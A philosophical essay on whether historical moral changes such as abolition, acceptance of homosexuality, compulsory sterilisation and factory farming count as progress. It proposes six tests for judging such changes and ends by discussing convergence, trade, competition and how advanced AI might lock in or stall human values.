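Huemer's coincidence looks much smaller if the changes influenced one another, as Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence*. Campaigners for women's rights borrowed arguments and tactics from campaigners for racial equality. Countries copied each other, applied pressure and negotiated, and children learned the resulting values. Governments negotiated the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the United Nations, so they did not each come to support it independently.

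Societies also went through similar changes in wealth, health, technology and schooling. Robin Hanson, for example, explains liberal values in terms of wealth. Two world wars gave many countries the same evidence of what conquest and racism could lead to. And societies with similar problems may arrive at similar norms. People who trade and work with strangers of other races and religions, for instance, need rules that don't depend on sharing a tribe.

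Reasoning has a place in Hopster's account too, as a demand for consistency. If a dog owner condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat, and can't name a relevant difference between the two, she has a reason to change one of her views. She can see this without any special insight into moral facts.

However, consistency doesn't determine which view she should change, since she could also decide that dog fighting is acceptable. Huemer asks where people get the idea that their own tribe isn't relevantly different from others, since logic alone doesn't supply it. Hopster answers that consistency works together with experience and social change, and that it has sometimes made societies less inclusive. This is a fair description of history, but it doesn't explain why societies so often became consistent by becoming more inclusive.

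Hopster's best evidence against Huemer is that people argued against slavery long before anyone organised to abolish it, so the injustice of slavery can't by itself explain why abolition came when it did. Hopster also says that interest groups demanding their due have usually driven moral change more than small groups of thinkers solving moral puzzles. British abolition fits this second claim less well because, although enslaved people did resist, the Quakers who started the campaign in Britain were acting on behalf of strangers.

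### Can facts that cause nothing explain progress?

Huemer accepts that moral facts don't cause anything, so the injustice of slavery didn't cause abolition. He thinks the injustice still explains abolition by making it predictable. If slavery is unjust, moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust, then abolition was likely.

Leffler (2024), in *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, argues that this is a poor explanation. Leffler's target is non-naturalist realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of us, are not part of the natural world and have no effects, but can be known by intuition. Conformity, prejudice and group habits all shape moral beliefs. If these influences are unconnected to the non-natural facts, our beliefs could match those facts only by a remarkable accident. If there is a connection, it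 needs to be explained, and Leffler thinks any explanation will do badly by the usual standards of science.

One hypothesis about why countries became more peaceful is that trade led people to think better of foreigners. It predicts that peace will grow where trade grows, which we can check. The hypothesis that experts intuited that war is wrong doesn't predict when or where they would do so. An observer couldn't tell an expert who had intuited a truth from one who had made a mistake, and the experts themselves might not be able to either.

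Huemer responds that mathematics has the same problem. Numbers don't cause anything either, yet we know that seven and five make twelve. This shows that we can know facts that have no effects. But mathematicians can settle most disputes by checking a proof, and a merchant who adds up badly loses money. Huemer has no comparable way to show that moral intuitions are usually right, and his explanation of abolition depends on moral beliefs becoming more accurate over time.

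The objection affects fewer people than it may seem to. Leffler takes moral progress for granted and asks which theory explains it best. A realist who thinks cruelty is wrong because of the suffering it causes can cite that suffering as a cause of reform, and so can someone who thinks moral standards depend on human attitudes.

### When a cause brings facts to light

A process that doesn't aim at truth can still help people find it. Merchants paid for accurate sea charts because they wanted to be rich, and their greed doesn't make the charts wrong. We judge a chart by how the surveyors measured the coast. Similarly, to judge a moral change, we need to know what its cause led people to learn.

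We can ask whether people would have condemned slavery if the facts had been different. This is more useful than asking whether they would have condemned it if it had been right, because it is hard to say what it would mean for slavery to be right. Suppose a reader sympathized with slaves because of reports of whippings and broken families. If those reports had been false and the reader had known it, the sympathy would have been weaker, so it responds to something relevant. A child who opposes slavery only because a teacher does would probably have opposed whatever the teacher opposed.

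Some of the causes that Cofnas and Hopster describe do well on this test. Elizabeth Freeman sued because she wanted to be free, and her lawsuit made a court consider whether slavery was compatible with the state's own principles. The growth of wage labour had nothing to do with concern for slaves, but it showed people that an economy could function without them. Blunden (2025) describes a general process of this kind, in which people judge more accurately how hard it would be to replace an existing institution. Someone who had defended slavery as regrettable but necessary could then see that there was an alternative.

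Growing sensitivity to violence is a less reassuring explanation for liberal values. A modern office worker may be more horrified by a flogging than a sailor in 1750 was, but the sailor knew far more about floggings. The office worker may have noticed something that the sailor was too used to floggings to see, or may just be squeamish. If people are just squeamish, hiding the violence should be enough to satisfy them. Cofnas notes that governments moved hangings out of public view before many of them abolished the death penalty, so squeamishness and moral insight may both have played a part.

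Even a cause that reveals relevant facts usually reveals only some of them. Self-interest makes people speak about their own injuries, so a society that learns mainly from complaints will hear little from prisoners and nothing from animals. We therefore have more reason to trust liberal values where those affected could speak than where they couldn't.

### Debunking the values that came before

If liberal values are discredited by their origins, older values are discredited by theirs too. Cofnas himself says that powerful people have often taught that respect for rank is a duty, and that politicians have stirred up contempt for some groups to strengthen their own position. Hierarchical societies spread because they won wars, and none of this required their values to be true.

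A debunking argument is therefore no reason to go back to the old values. If a judge learns that both witnesses in a dispute took bribes, she should disregard both and look for other evidence rather than believe whichever spoke first.

Huemer thinks the comparison favours liberalism. The beliefs that one's own group is superior, that conquest is glorious and that a wife's adultery deserves death look like products of genes or competition between groups. Belief in the equality of all people seems to go against both. But sympathy and the wish not to be dominated also have natural causes, and they can lead people towards equality. Huemer also lists the greater importance of one's own offspring among the apparent biases, so his reasoning would count against the belief that parents owe more to their own children than to other people's. Few liberals would give up that belief, which suggests that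 an evolutionary origin isn't enough to discredit a belief.

Sceptics often argue that anyone born in the American South two centuries ago would have approved of slavery. Sauer objects that this leaves out the slaves and the other Southerners who wanted abolition. He adds that supporters and opponents of slavery aren't in the same position, because societies that have tried both slavery and freedom don't want slavery back.

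Napoleon's restoration of slavery in the French colonies is an exception, but the people who wanted it back had not been slaves. In Saint-Domingue, people who had lived both as slaves and as free people fought the army Napoleon sent. The judgement of people who have lived under both arrangements is good evidence about which is better for them, though weaker evidence about which is better for everyone else. We can use this evidence without first deciding whether moral realism is true.

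### If there is no moral truth to find

Antirealists believe that no moral truths exist independently of us, so they can't fault a process for failing to track such truths. But the causes of a value can still matter. Suppose a man despises immigrants and then learns that a politician invented the crimes he blames them for. He can conclude that he has no good reason for his contempt without deciding whether contempt is ever objectively wrong.

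The question is whether we would endorse the process that formed our values if we understood how it worked. Someone who learns that a peaceful upbringing made her hate cruelty will probably be glad of it, and wouldn't wish she had grown up among public executions instead. Someone who learns that he holds an opinion only because the first few members of his party happened to like it may lose confidence in it, because he wouldn't choose to form his opinions that way.

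People judge the process that gave them their values by those same values, so their endorsement is only weak evidence that the process is good. Failure to endorse it is more informative, because they are then rejecting the source of the values they judge it by. For example, a liberal who believes in the equality of all people may have thought that her country had weighed foreigners' interests and found good reasons to give them less. If she reads Cofnas's explanation of why equality mostly stops at the border and learns that foreigners got less because they couldn't vote, strike or riot, her own liberal values give her reason to reconsider how much her country owes them.

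## Tests for telling a good moral change from an accidental one

Many of the tests that philosophers have proposed for whole societies concern how a moral change came about, rather than whether we like the result. Anderson (2023) argues in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* that judging the result directly begs the question in favour of our preferred answer. She thinks that if a society changed its norms through learning, we have reason to believe the new norms are better. A society can learn by correcting biases, or through "experiments in living", in which people try out new norms and see whether they can accept the consequences.

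### Challenge by the people affected

The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet thought that slavery and the exclusion of women both violated people's rights. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately, but under his plan for ending slavery, most children then being born into it would have stayed enslaved for decades, partly to save their owners from ruin. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson attributes the difference to bias, which led Condorcet to discount the suffering of enslaved people even though his principles were sound.

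Anderson thinks powerful people tend to make rules that suit them and then assume the rules suit everyone. Careful thought rarely corrects this, so other people have to challenge the powerful in ways they can't ignore. For example, John Newton, a devout Christian, felt no scruples about trading in slaves. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he looked back on this with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

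Challenges include actions as well as arguments. Slaves kept escaping north, and there was no similar movement of free workers south into slavery. This was evidence against Southern slaveholders' written claims that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson compares such challenges to blind trials in medicine, which make results more reliable but don't guarantee that they are true.

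Anderson also thinks freed people improved on the abolitionists' ideas. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where former slaves disputed the terms of their work. In each place they ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for.

A bad movement can challenge the established order too. The Ku Klux Klan had several million members at its height in the 1920s, and many of them believed that immigrants, Catholics and Black Americans were taking their country from them. Anderson could reply that the Klan was defending privilege rather than correcting the bias of the powerful. That is true, but this reply requires us to decide who is oppressing whom, and the two sides often disagree about that.

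The test also misses improvements in how we treat those who can't organise, such as animals and small children. Legislatures have passed laws to protect both, so challenge from below can't be the only way moral views improve.

### Informed and inclusive discussion

Philip Kitcher counts a moral change as progressive if it would survive an endless series of ideal discussions. These would include anyone with a stake in the rule, whether or not they could protest. He calls the method democratic contractualism, and Kellogg (2022) lists its eleven principles in a review of Kitcher's *Moral Progress*. When someone resents what the accepted morality permits, the discussion must represent every stakeholder's perspective, use only claims consistent with the best available information, and engage the participants with one another. Kitcher also wants societies to review some of their assumptions even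 when nobody complains, which could help people who have learned to accept a bad situation.

Kitcher intends this method for real people to use. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he calls France's Citizens' Convention on Climate a good start, and says such discussions should represent future generations too. He thinks abolition and the emancipation of women took longer than necessary because nobody used a method like his.

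One commentator on Kitcher's book objects that much moral progress has come from oppressed people seizing power, not from conversation. Kellogg agrees that nobody invited the suffragists to converse, but thinks that neither talk nor power explains how people give up firm preferences. Conflict can change the terms of a dispute. For example, the prosecution of Jack Kevorkian, an American doctor who helped patients die, led people to consider more than whether such deaths were suicide or homicide. These are objections to conversation as an explanation of moral change, but we could still use it as a test by asking whether a change brought about by conflict would have survived a fair discussion.

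The test is harder to defend in the case of compulsory sterilisation. In 1927 much of what passed for the best available information came from doctors and biologists who supported the policy, and a discussion might well have let doctors speak for their patients. Such a discussion could have met Kitcher's conditions, as people then understood them, and still approved the laws. Later discussions would probably have caught the mistake, but nobody can wait for an endless series of them to finish. In practice we can reopen the question when we have better information, and when people whom others once spoke for can speak for themselves.

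### Deepening a value already held

Michele Moody-Adams thinks people make moral progress when they better understand a concept they already have. People who condemn cruelty, for instance, may come to see that flogging sailors is cruel. *The Idea of Moral Progress* (Moody-Adams 1999) adds that practices progress when people build this deeper understanding into their behaviour and institutions. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), progress in this sense is always local. The world can become freer under a particular conception of freedom, but we can't say it has become better overall. Moody-Adams's later book, *Making Space for Justice*, credits social movements from abolitionism to #MeToo with much of the inquiry that deepens moral understanding.

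This test has the advantage of holding people to a value of their own rather than an outsider's. But it is easy to pass, because almost any change can look like a deeper understanding of something people already valued. Augustine first opposed using force against the Donatists, a rival group of Christians, and later defended it as a form of love because it might save their souls. Supporters of sterilisation likewise appealed to compassion and public health.

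Some good changes may fail these tests. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* disputes the idea that practices improve because people first gain a moral insight. The decline of foot-binding supports this objection, since many village families seem to have stopped when girls' handwork lost its value rather than because they thought harder about cruelty. It is therefore more useful to ask what led people to extend a concept. New facts or testimony from those affected would be good reasons, but a wish to justify what people already wanted would not.

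### Conditions for inclusion, and institutions that preserve it

Buchanan and Powell argue that evolution did not make humans too tribal to extend moral concern beyond their own group. On their account, people evolved to become hostile to outsiders when they see signs of danger from them, such as disease, violence or competition for scarce food, and can be much more open when they don't. Moral concern for outsiders therefore depends on safety, good health, a productive economy and institutions that let strangers cooperate.

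A moral change that came from greater safety can reverse if the dangers return, or if someone persuades people that they have. Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as carriers of disease, in a country with modern medicine. So when a society begins to exclude a group, it makes sense to check whether the supposed danger is real. But safety doesn't guarantee good values. Denmark and Sweden were peaceful democracies when they passed their sterilisation laws, and rich, secure countries built the first factory farms.

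Sauer is more optimistic in *Moral Teleology*, arguing that several mechanisms push societies towards moral improvement, though without any guarantee or final goal. Scientists disprove claims about differences between groups, movements demand equality, people try new ways of living together, and growing societies include more people in cooperation on fairer terms. He locates progress in institutions rather than individual minds because institutions can store these gains and pass them on. For example, a law against beating children can protect a child whose parents have never thought about whether beating is wrong.

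Institutions can preserve mistakes in the same way. Alberta kept its sterilisation law until 1972, long after geneticists had rejected much of the reasoning behind it. Institutions are therefore most likely to lead to improvement when they can correct what they preserve, for example through courts that hear complaints from patients as well as doctors, or laws that expire unless the legislature renews them.

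### Content or learning

Anderson treats learning as evidence of progress, but the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi goes further and argues that progress consists in learning. Ebner-Landy's *Norm Smuggling* describes Jaeggi's view that a successful way of life solves its problems, learns and deals rationally with crises. Jaeggi applied this idea to history in *Progress and Regression*, which appeared in English in 2025. If droughts regularly cause famine and a society still builds no granaries, its deeper problem is that something is stopping it from learning. Jaeggi defines progress as overcoming such obstacles and regression as blocked learning. She hopes to avoid ranking societies by how closely they resemble the West, a practice that colonial powers used to justify conquest.

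Critics replied the same year that we also have to judge what changed. The officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews drew on experience to solve what they saw as a problem. Fewer infant deaths are an improvement even if nobody has become better at learning. Opponents of immigration also say they have learned from experience, and anyone who calls this a failure to learn is relying partly on a view about immigration.

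The dispute looks easier to resolve if we treat learning as evidence that a change is good, rather than as what makes it good. A well-run trial gives us reason to trust a drug, but the drug is good because it cures people. *The Concept of Moral Progress* (Albersmeier, 2022) distinguishes moral progress from improvements that no agent brought about, so someone can welcome a fall in infant deaths without crediting anyone with moral learning. Anderson's approach also gives the right answer about Wannsee, because the officials gave their victims no say. But excluding the victims counts against the meeting only if they mattered, so even this test depends on a judgement about whose lives count.

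### Six tests

The first two tests below come from Anderson and Kitcher, the third from the debate over debunking, and the fourth from arguments about moral convergence. The fifth draws on Buchanan and Powell's account of reversal and Sauer's account of institutions. The sixth comes from the history of abolition, where signing a petition required much less sacrifice than decades of naval patrols.

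1. People corrected factual errors that had supported the old view. A cruel policy can pass this test if its supporters have accurate facts and bad aims. A government could know exactly which diseases are hereditary and still sterilise people by force.
2. Society heard the people affected. A bad change can pass if those in power listen and then ignore what they hear, or if people have grown so used to a harmful custom that they defend it.
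3. People still hold the view after learning how it arose. Someone who reveres a king may be delighted to learn that his opinions came from royal propaganda.
4. Several societies reached it independently. They may have given in to the same temptation rather than shared an insight.
5. It persists when the power behind it weakens. Bad customs can also last through habit, or because nobody dares to be the first to stop.
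6. It costs its supporters something. Many crusaders gave up their savings or their lives, so sacrifice is better evidence that people are sincere than that they are right.

The table applies these tests to four changes, using what we know now. It includes factory farming because the industry's growth changed what societies accept as an ordinary way to treat animals, even though few people campaigned for that change on moral grounds.

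| Test | Abolition of slavery | Acceptance of homosexuality | Compulsory sterilisation | Growth of factory farming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | Yes: slaves were not content | Yes: contact corrected false beliefs | No: it relied on bad genetics | No: it spread without any such correction |
| Those affected heard | Partly: mainly through escape, revolt and testimony | Yes: gay people led the campaign | No | No |
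| Holds once its origin is known | Yes | Mostly | No | Doubtful |
| Reached independently | Barely | Partly | Barely: countries shared one scientific movement | Barely: countries copied a cheap method |
| Persists when power weakens | Yes, so far | Too early to tell | No, though some laws lasted for decades | Not yet tested |
| Costs supporters | Yes for the country, little for most people | Little for most, a great deal for some | Very little | No: it saves them money |

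### The hard entries

Abolition does worst on the test of independence. The enslaved people of Haiti freed themselves, but 80,000 Hours describes the British campaign as the start of the only persistent effort in history to ban slavery. Slavery arose separately in many parts of the world, so it would do much better than abolition if we simply counted independent origins.

Kitcher (2012) writes that human societies have carried out "experiments of living" for tens of thousands of years. Slavery's long history in many societies is weak evidence in its favor, because slaveholding societies rarely let slaves judge the results. Agreement between societies is much stronger evidence for a rule when each society has heard from the people the rule harms, so the fourth test partly depends on the second.

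Abolition does better on the persistence test. Britain can no longer force other countries to ban slavery, yet slavery is still illegal everywhere. However, other powerful countries also came to oppose slavery, so abolition still had strong backing after Britain declined. We haven't seen what would happen if most of the world's strongest states wanted slavery back.

Some causes of the acceptance of homosexuality do better on the third test than others. Someone who changed her mind after getting to know a gay colleague can look back on the change with approval, because she learned something about him. Someone who followed a party leader has less reason to trust the change. The fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage since 2022 may show who changed their minds for which reason. Most of the national gain in support has lasted so far, but it may take another decade to learn how much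 of it depended on leaders.

The test of what supporters sacrificed has a mixed result here too. Gay people who came out early risked their jobs and families, while most straight supporters gave up almost nothing. We therefore can't tell from most supporters' behaviour how strongly they believed in the change. This doesn't count against the change, since a good reform may require little sacrifice.

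Sterilisation clearly fails the tests now, but it would have looked better in 1930. Many educated people thought it corrected old errors about heredity, and its adoption in Denmark, Alberta and many American states could have looked like independent agreement. Supporters who learned where the idea came from would have found respected scientists, and nobody could yet know how long the laws would last. But people could already see that the patients had little say, and that supporters risked little while the patients lost the chance to have children. A cautious person could have objected on those grounds without knowing any genetics.

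In factory farming, both cages and a ban on them would fail the second test, because animals can't speak at a hearing. But their behavior is evidence of what they want, much as escapes were evidence of what slaves wanted. In experiments, hens have pushed through weighted doors to reach a nest before laying. The evidence from hens is less complete, because a hen can't tell us what she would choose among arrangements she has never seen.

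The third test is also hard to apply to factory farming. Many people know that farms confine animals to make meat cheaper, and they buy the meat anyway. But students in the university classes on meat ethics were more likely to call eating factory-farmed meat unethical after the reading and discussion. The students had read an argument as well as facts, so this doesn't prove that knowledge alone would change people's minds, but it suggests that people accept factory farming partly because they haven't looked at it closely.

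### When the tests disagree

Counting how many tests a moral change passes would be misleading, because the tests overlap. People learned that slaves weren't content largely by paying attention to slaves, so passes on the first and second tests partly reflect the same evidence.

Abolition passes most of the tests but does badly on independence. This gives us reason to doubt that it was inevitable, but much less reason to doubt that it was good. People can make real discoveries by accident, as they did with penicillin. Acceptance of homosexuality does well on the test of hearing those affected and less well on the cost test. The hearing test should count for more here, because gay people could report directly how the old rules had affected them.

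The tests gave the most conflicting results for sterilisation in 1930. The ones that correctly indicated a problem were whether officials had heard from the patients and whether supporters bore the burden themselves. This is only one case, but those two tests are worth taking seriously because people who gain from a rule and never hear from those it harms are unlikely to find out that they are wrong. Factory farming today also benefits people who never hear from the animals it harms.

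Some of these tests hardly apply to animals and people not yet born, so the tests can give different results. Future generations can't protest for a law that protects them or confirm that it helped. We have to rely more on factual knowledge and on whether the law's supporters are willing to give something up for others' benefit. Both can mislead, since a generation might make great sacrifices for descendants who would have preferred something else.

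### Whether the tests are liberal values in disguise

Someone who values rank, piety or tradition above equality might object that these tests were bound to favour liberal changes. Anderson and Kitcher developed their methods while thinking about abolition and similar reforms, so those reforms unsurprisingly do well. The objection is fair for some of the tests but much weaker for others.

The most neutral test is whether a change corrected factual errors. A general who cares only about conquest still needs true reports from the battlefield, and a priest who wants to punish witches has reason to care whether the accused woman cursed anyone. The test of independence is nearly as neutral. Deuteronomy, written long before modern liberalism, requires two or three witnesses to convict someone of a crime. A traditionalist may like the test of persistence even more than a liberal does, because old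 customs have had more time to pass it. People with very different moralities also respect those who make sacrifices for their beliefs.

The third test lets people judge the origin of a view by their own standards. This makes it fair to everyone, but people will therefore disagree about the result. A devout Catholic who learns that a belief came from Church teaching may become more confident in it, while a liberal who learns that one of her beliefs came from the same source may become less confident in it.

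The test of hearing those affected is the most open to the charge. It assumes that people's judgements of their own lives deserve weight, and Kitcher also requires sympathy for everyone with a stake. We can defend a weaker version without assuming that people are equal. Slaveholders claimed that slaves were happy, and anyone who wanted to check this had to find out from the slaves. Even a king who cared only about keeping his throne would need to know which of his subjects were desperate.

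This defence shows why a ruler should want the information, but not why he should care about his subjects' suffering for its own sake. The tests that assume the least about morality are also easy for a cruel society to pass. If the test is whether people have their facts right, the officials at Wannsee could have passed it by planning genocide with accurate railway timetables. Slavery would pass a test of whether a practice arose independently in many places, and foot-binding, which lasted about a thousand years, would pass a test of whether a practice endured.

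A traditionalist who rejects the second test still has to explain why a group's complaints shouldn't count. He might say the people complaining are mistaken about what is good for them, as slaveholders did when they said slaves were better off than free workers. We can check that claim against what people choose when they are free to leave. Or he might say their suffering doesn't matter. None of the six tests can prove him wrong about that, but he can no longer present his view as a better understanding of what those people need.

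## Where history would lead by default

Even if the end of legal slavery, votes for women and the acceptance of homosexuality were real improvements, the processes behind them might still fail to correct what remains wrong. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss this problem in *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay from the research group Forethought. They expect advanced AI to arrive, but their arguments about past progress apply equally to a history without it.

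Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that the best futures are a narrow target, so one serious mistake could lose most of the value. For example, a society could be rich, free and peaceful and still cause enormous suffering on its farms. Humanity would probably hit that target if most people with power came to an accurate view of what is good and wanted to act on it, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this will happen.

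### Agreement on useful things

People who disagree about religion and politics usually still want health, wealth and freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is weak evidence of shared basic values, because these goods help with nearly any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters will support a malaria vaccine, and so will someone who thinks people should get whatever they want. But if everyone were already healthy and rich, the first might favour a life of constant bliss, while the second might object that a person in that state hardly wants anything.

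Without advanced AI, people could take a very long time to run out of shared projects. Many people are still poor or ill, so agreement on useful goods could keep producing improvements for generations. This agreement would help least on questions where people's basic values differ.

More reflection might also drive people apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral thinkers to walkers who set out from the same spot. Two walkers whose directions differ by 10 degrees will be less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. On this view, people agree as much as they do partly because they haven't thought for very long.

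The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place. If the arguments for one moral view are much stronger than those for any other, people are more like travellers from different villages heading for the same city. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that moral realism makes this more likely. But they expect that the moral truth, if there is one, would strike most people as very strange, and that many would avoid learning it or decline to act on it. If there is no such truth, they see little reason for people with different starting points to come to agree.

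### One wave of liberal values

Liberal values may have spread through a single process that could easily have gone differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first. Modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union the Cold War. The unusual politics behind British abolition is consistent with this view.

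Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider two explanations on which the wave was less accidental. Industrial economies may favour liberal values, perhaps because liberal societies do better economically. Or countries may have become more alike in their values because similar values make trade easier and war less likely. Both causes could continue for a long time in a world without advanced AI, but they would do little for anyone whose treatment doesn't affect growth, trade or peace.

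### Victims who can't speak for themselves

Many past gains came because the people who were suffering protested, went on strike or persuaded others to join them. Chickens can't do any of this. There were no factory farms in 1900, but by 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Humans now kill about 200 million chickens a day. If chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to, then an enormous harm grew in the same century in which most women gained the vote.

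People sometimes campaign for others, as British petitioners did against the slave trade. Enslaved people helped that cause by escaping, testifying and revolting, but campaigners for chickens have no such help. Technology could add more victims who don't help their own cause, since people might design digital minds that willingly accept servitude and never complain, even if that servitude is bad.

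People who never come to exist can't complain either. Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, so they count an extra happy life as an improvement. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the country would now have more than a billion people. On the total utilitarian view, the move to smaller families may have been an enormous loss, though most people would count women's control over childbearing as progress. The sum is less clear than it looks, because a billion Americans would also eat far more chickens, whose suffering counts too. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such examples disputable, but the examples make it harder to treat the past two centuries as steady progress, even for someone who has settled on a single moral theory.

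### How much of the possible value to expect

In *What We Owe the Future*, Will MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments in the new essay raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent. In a summary of the essay, he says the main reason for optimism is that people with good values might be able to trade with everyone else.

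The estimate is a judgement, and it covers futures with advanced AI rather than unguided history alone. It also uses a very demanding comparison, since MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, takes the best feasible future to be one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of a low-scoring future as barren, because a world with a tiny fraction of the possible value could still be far better than ours, with real joy and freedom.

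A reader in the same discussion objected that the series assumes the future will be good on balance. Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill had left out bad futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely. That omission matters a great deal for farmed animals. If their suffering outweighs the good in people's lives, a future that greatly expanded factory farming would be worse than no future at all.

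### Grounds for optimism

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that such pessimism underrates the ordinary liberal institutions of markets and democratic government. They compare the pessimists to Karl Marx, who identified real dangers in early industrial capitalism but didn't foresee how societies would respond. Democracies later built welfare states, and wages rose far above those of Marx's time.

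Democracies can correct errors even when voters know little about policy. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. Legislatures can also change their own rules for making decisions, so a society doesn't have to get its institutions right the first time. This is good reason to expect democracies to eventually deal with harms that voters feel, but much less reason to expect them to help chickens, because voters may see cheap meat as a sign that things are going well.

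Growing knowledge could help more with that problem. Some moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for instance, only because they expect different consequences. Research on animal pain could help hens in some of the ways that testimony helped slaves. But people must be willing to look at the evidence, and MacAskill worries that they will avoid moral truths that would require them to change.

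Goldstein and Salib reply that a group that cuts itself off to protect its beliefs may die out, while one that talks to everyone risks changing its beliefs. If open discussion favours true ideas over merely catchy ones, better views should win in the end, but that condition is hard to meet. It also isn't clear that avoiding arguments always does a group much harm, since a company director who refuses to watch slaughterhouse footage can still run the company well.

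Trade could improve the future without requiring people to agree on values. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine the majority taking our galaxy and the minority taking all the other galaxies people can reach, which would give both groups nearly everything they want. The same principle could help animals today. If a farmer would give up cages for $2 a hen, and people who care about hens would pay $5, both sides gain from any price in between, even if the farmer doesn't care about hens.

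Trade works less well if everyone always wants more. A group that values its billionth galaxy as much as its first has little reason to give one up. Goldstein and Salib answer that such groups could still gain by specialising, for example if one developed better engines and the other better computers. But wealth alone may not make people generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, about 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

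Threats are a more serious problem. Someone who learns that others will pay to protect animals could threaten to mistreat more of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could destroy much of the future's value, if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones. They aren't sure a legal system could reliably prevent such threats.

Goldstein and Salib don't think their case depends much on moral progress, because markets can serve people well even when those people are selfish. But the economic theorems they rely on measure welfare by how far people get what they want. Hens have no money to spend, so they benefit from markets only if someone with money cares about them.

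Another reader in the discussion thread questioned aiming at the best future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill compare to a small island that a ship is trying to reach. The reader would rather improve the ship, so that it moves reliably into better waters even if it never finds the island. This seems sensible when nobody knows what the best future looks like, but society would still need some way to tell whether it was getting better or worse.

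### When competition decides

People may not get to choose the future. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but a group that preferred the old life couldn't keep it by refusing to farm.

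Competition may turn out to be stronger than it looks today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although Assadi thinks this puts them at an economic disadvantage. He argues that they can do so because most people live far above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for any one set of customs to drive out the rest. If growth eventually stopped and populations kept rising, neither condition would hold. Assadi worries that selection between cultures could then become strong again, whereas Robin Hanson worries that it has become too weak.

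Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which might let people choose instead:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but make life worse. It would have to last, since even a million years of unity would cover only a small part of the time for which the Earth can support life.
- Separate groups could agree on limits and enforce them. Fishers in Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by dividing the sea into numbered places and rotating through them, and governments worked together to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
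- Defence could become much easier than attack, so that a group could live as it liked without its rivals taking over. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands had this protection until farmers' ships could reach them.

If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without any of these conditions, its probability is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

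Suppose someone puts these at 60, 70 and 70 per cent, which multiply to about 29 per cent. To get the product below 5 per cent with three equal probabilities, they would have to be at least 63 per cent confident at each step that the condition will hold. These figures are invented and assume that humanity survives, but they illustrate Assadi's point that dismissing the danger requires a lot of confidence about the distant future.

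An evolutionary future needn't be terrible. As Assadi says, the present world came largely from competition and contains many good things. But the customs that help a group win don't always make its members' lives go well, and they may be much worse for outsiders. The conditions that prevent such a future don't guarantee a good one either. A world government could abolish factory farming everywhere, or it could protect the industry for as long as it ruled.

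### What advanced AI could change

History without advanced AI is already becoming hypothetical, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. More capable systems could help people reflect by finding mistakes in arguments, settling factual disputes and suggesting considerations nobody had thought of. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to become better at ethical reasoning than any human, but they doubt people will want its help in questioning their own values. Politicians usually choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and people may choose AI advisers in the same way.

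AI could also lock in present values. Assadi notes that values now change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems needn't age, and their owners could restore an earlier copy if a system's goals began to change. If people had been able to lock in their values in 1700, they might have preserved slavery, and doing so now might preserve factory farming.

Goldstein and Salib think permanent lock-in is less likely than this suggests. The best-known argument for lock-in depends on an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which has never existed. Elections, rights and the separation of powers help prevent one from emerging.

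Values could become harder to change even without such an institution. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper, model people whose personal assistants learn their values and then influence them. Circumstances keep changing, and so do the values that work best in them. People learn from experience, but an assistant pulls them back towards its record of what they used to value. Leaving out random changes and the influence of neighbours, and supposing that circumstances change at a steady rate, the model's equations imply that people's values eventually trail behind by a fixed distance:

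distance = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Here v is how fast the best-fitting values move, w is how quickly people learn from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's influence, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record. Suppose v is 1 point a year and w and α are both 0.1.

| Share of the gap between its record and the user's values that the assistant closes each year | How far the user's values trail behind |
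|---|---|
| No assistant | 10 points |
| 50% | 12 points |
| 10% | 20 points |
| 2% | 60 points |
| 0% | The distance keeps growing |

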